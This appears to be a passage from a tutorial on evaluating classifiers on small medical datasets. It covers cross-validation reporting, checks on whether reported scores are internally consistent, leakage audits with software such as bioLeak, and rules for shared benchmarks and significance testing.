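> The dataset has one record from each of 100 patients, 10 of whom have the disease. We used logistic regression with four blood measurements. We based the choice of measurements, the penalty and the 20% risk threshold on earlier studies, and tried no other configuration on these data. Each of the ten folds had 1 positive and 9 negatives, so each model trained on 9 positives and 81 negatives. We learned the medians for missing values, the scaling and the coefficients from those 90 patients alone, and did not oversample. We repeated the cross-validation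 20 times, with seeds 1 to 20, and report averages over the runs. In each run, we summed the counts across folds and averaged the folds' AUCs. The model flagged 6.0 of the 10 sick patients (range 5 to 7) and 9.0 of the 90 healthy ones (range 6 to 12). Its sensitivity was 60% (95% Wilson interval for 10 patients: 31% to 83%) and its precision was 40%. Its AUC was 0.80 (95% interval from the variance formula for 10 positives and 90 negatives: 0.63 to 0.97). Both intervals treat the model as fixed, so they are probably too narrow. Accuracy was 87%, compared with 90% for labelling everyone healthy. The supplement contains our code, fold assignments and predictions.

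The longer version lets readers see how weak and uncertain the result is. If the clinic had compared 20 configurations, it would also need to list them, describe the inner folds, and say how many times it looked at the outer scores before choosing its final procedure.

### Are the reported scores possible?

A reader who knows the class counts can check some results without any data. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, use the fact that the four counts behind a score are whole numbers. If a test set has p positives and n negatives, the true positives and true negatives determine the other two counts. The simplest version of the test works like this:

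1. List every possible pair of true positives (from 0 to p) and true negatives (from 0 to n).
2. Calculate the reported metrics for each pair.
3. Keep the pairs that match every reported score, allowing for rounding.
4. If no pair is left, the scores cannot have come from the described test.

A score v rounded to three decimals, for example, could have been anything from v − 0.0005 to v + 0.0005. The running example has 11 × 91 = 1,001 possible pairs, and a few scores quickly narrow them down:

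| Reported scores | Pairs that fit |
|---|---|
| Accuracy 0.90 | 11 |
| Accuracy 0.90, sensitivity 0.50 | 1 |
| Accuracy 0.90, sensitivity 0.50, F1 0.50 | 1 |
| Accuracy 0.90, sensitivity 0.50, F1 0.67 | 0 |

The last two rows use the ten-fold example from the section on combining scores, where an analyst could get an F1 of 0.67 by dropping the folds with undefined precision. A reader who assumed the counts were pooled would find 0.67 impossible, and could ask how the researchers calculated it.

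Fazekas and Kovács provide a faster version of the test in a free Python package, *mlscorecheck*. It handles 20 metrics when the scores come from one set of counts. For scores averaged over folds, it handles only accuracy, sensitivity, specificity (the share of negatives correctly labelled) and balanced accuracy, so it can't check an averaged F1 score.

A related calculation can reveal that researchers balanced the test data. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, with the prevalence π as the weight, so

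π = (accuracy − specificity) / (sensitivity − specificity)

Suppose a paper describes 10 positives and 90 negatives but reports an accuracy of 0.950, a sensitivity of 0.967 and a specificity of 0.933. The prevalence implied by these figures is (accuracy − specificity) / (sensitivity − specificity), which is 50%. Rounding could put the true value anywhere between 47% and 53%, but not at 10%. The formula also holds for averages over repeats and over folds with the same class counts. It becomes unreliable when sensitivity and specificity are almost equal, because small rounding errors then change the result a lot.

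A prevalence of 50% would suggest that the researchers had oversampled before splitting. It would not prove leakage, since they might have discarded negatives or balanced each test fold separately. Similarly, a failed consistency test proves that something in the scores or the assumed setup is wrong, but it does not identify the error, which may be a typing error.

Passing the test is weak evidence of quality, because a model with severe leakage still produces real counts and therefore consistent scores. The test is most useful for screening many papers at once. Fazekas and Kovács earlier applied this approach to more than 100 papers on finding blood vessels in retinal images and showed that most of them ranked algorithms by scores that were not directly comparable.

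### What leakage software can find

With the data and code, a reader can look for leakage directly. The R package by Korkmaz, bioLeak, both builds safe folds and audits finished analyses. The audit has four main parts:

- comparing the score with scores from shuffled labels;
- testing whether the folds are associated with a laboratory batch or study;
- looking for single features that are suspiciously good at predicting the outcome;
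- looking for duplicate or nearly duplicate cases.

The package can also run a suspect analysis next to a clean one and estimate the difference in their scores, with a confidence interval. This is the most informative check when an analyst suspects a particular step, because it estimates how much that step changes the score on that dataset.

Every part of the audit needs human judgement. Whether the software finds near-duplicates depends on the features it compares and on how similar two cases must be to count as a match. Leaving out one study at a time should produce an association between folds and studies, even though that association looks suspicious.

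Suspicious features are harder to identify in small samples. The best of 5,000 useless genes can have an AUC of about 0.83 in the running example, so a high score for one feature does not prove leakage. Software also cannot easily tell whether a feature would be available in practice. Kapoor and colleagues describe a commercial model for predicting sepsis that used antibiotic prescriptions as a feature, although doctors usually prescribe antibiotics after diagnosing sepsis. Recognising this problem takes someone who knows when hospitals record such data.

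Software also cannot audit steps that happened before it received the data. If a collaborator chose the genes using all the outcomes and sent only those genes, every later step could be correct and pass the audit, but the score would still be inflated.

### Rules for a shared benchmark

When many teams evaluate their methods on the same small benchmark dataset, the best results can be due to luck, even if each team is careful. Baygin and colleagues would reserve the word "test" for data that play no role in developing a model. A public set of folds no longer meets that standard once teams use its scores to improve their methods.

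The organisers should publish one set of folds that keeps each patient's records together and spreads the positives as evenly as possible. If every team uses the same folds, none gains an advantage from an easier split. But if the labels are public, anyone can still tune on the test folds.

Hiding the labels helps only if the organisers also limit submissions. If a website returns the exact accuracy on 100 hidden patients, a team could change one patient's prediction at a time, see whether the score rises or falls, and work out every label in 101 submissions. Even honest teams benefit from luck when they submit several models, because the best of ten useless models can average an AUC of 0.65 when the test set has ten positives. The organisers could allow one or two scored submissions per team, or reveal no scores until the end.

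Ten positives are too few to set aside a hidden test set. Teams should instead submit their whole learning procedure as code, which the organisers run on the fixed folds, giving it only the training labels each time. All tuning must happen inside the training folds, and every team should get the same computing budget, because otherwise a heavily tuned method can beat a baseline that nobody tried to improve.

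The organisers should also state the smallest difference that the benchmark can detect. For sensitivity, only the positives that one model finds and the other misses provide evidence about which is better. If the models are equally good, each of these patients is equally likely to have been found by either one. With six such patients, the chance that the same model found them all is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3%. With five, it is 6%. In the running example, which has ten positives, the smallest difference that is significant at the usual 5% level is therefore 60 percentage points, when one model finds six positives that the other misses and misses none that the other finds.

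Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points takes far more data. Suppose only the first model finds 15% of the positives, and only the second finds another 5%. A standard sample-size formula gives about 155 positives for an 80% chance of a significant result, or about 1,550 patients at a prevalence of 10%. This calculation compares two fixed models, so a claim that one learning procedure is generally better would need still more data.

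An ordinary significance test on the fold scores would hide this limit. Zeng and colleagues shuffled the same share of labels in two copies of the same data, so that models trained on either copy would perform equally well on average. After one run of ten-fold cross-validation, the usual paired tests found a significant difference about 19% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The figure rose to 77% after 30 repeats because these tests treat each repeat as new evidence.

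Zeng and colleagues' SHARP test changes the cross-validation to produce pairs of independent results from separate halves of the data, so researchers can estimate the correlation between scores instead of assuming it. Of the 13 tests compared in their simulations, SHARP had the best overall balance between avoiding false positives and detecting real differences. In the running example, each half would contain only about five positive cases. Organisers of a benchmark that small should expect most of the leading entries to be tied, and should publish the ranking with that warning.
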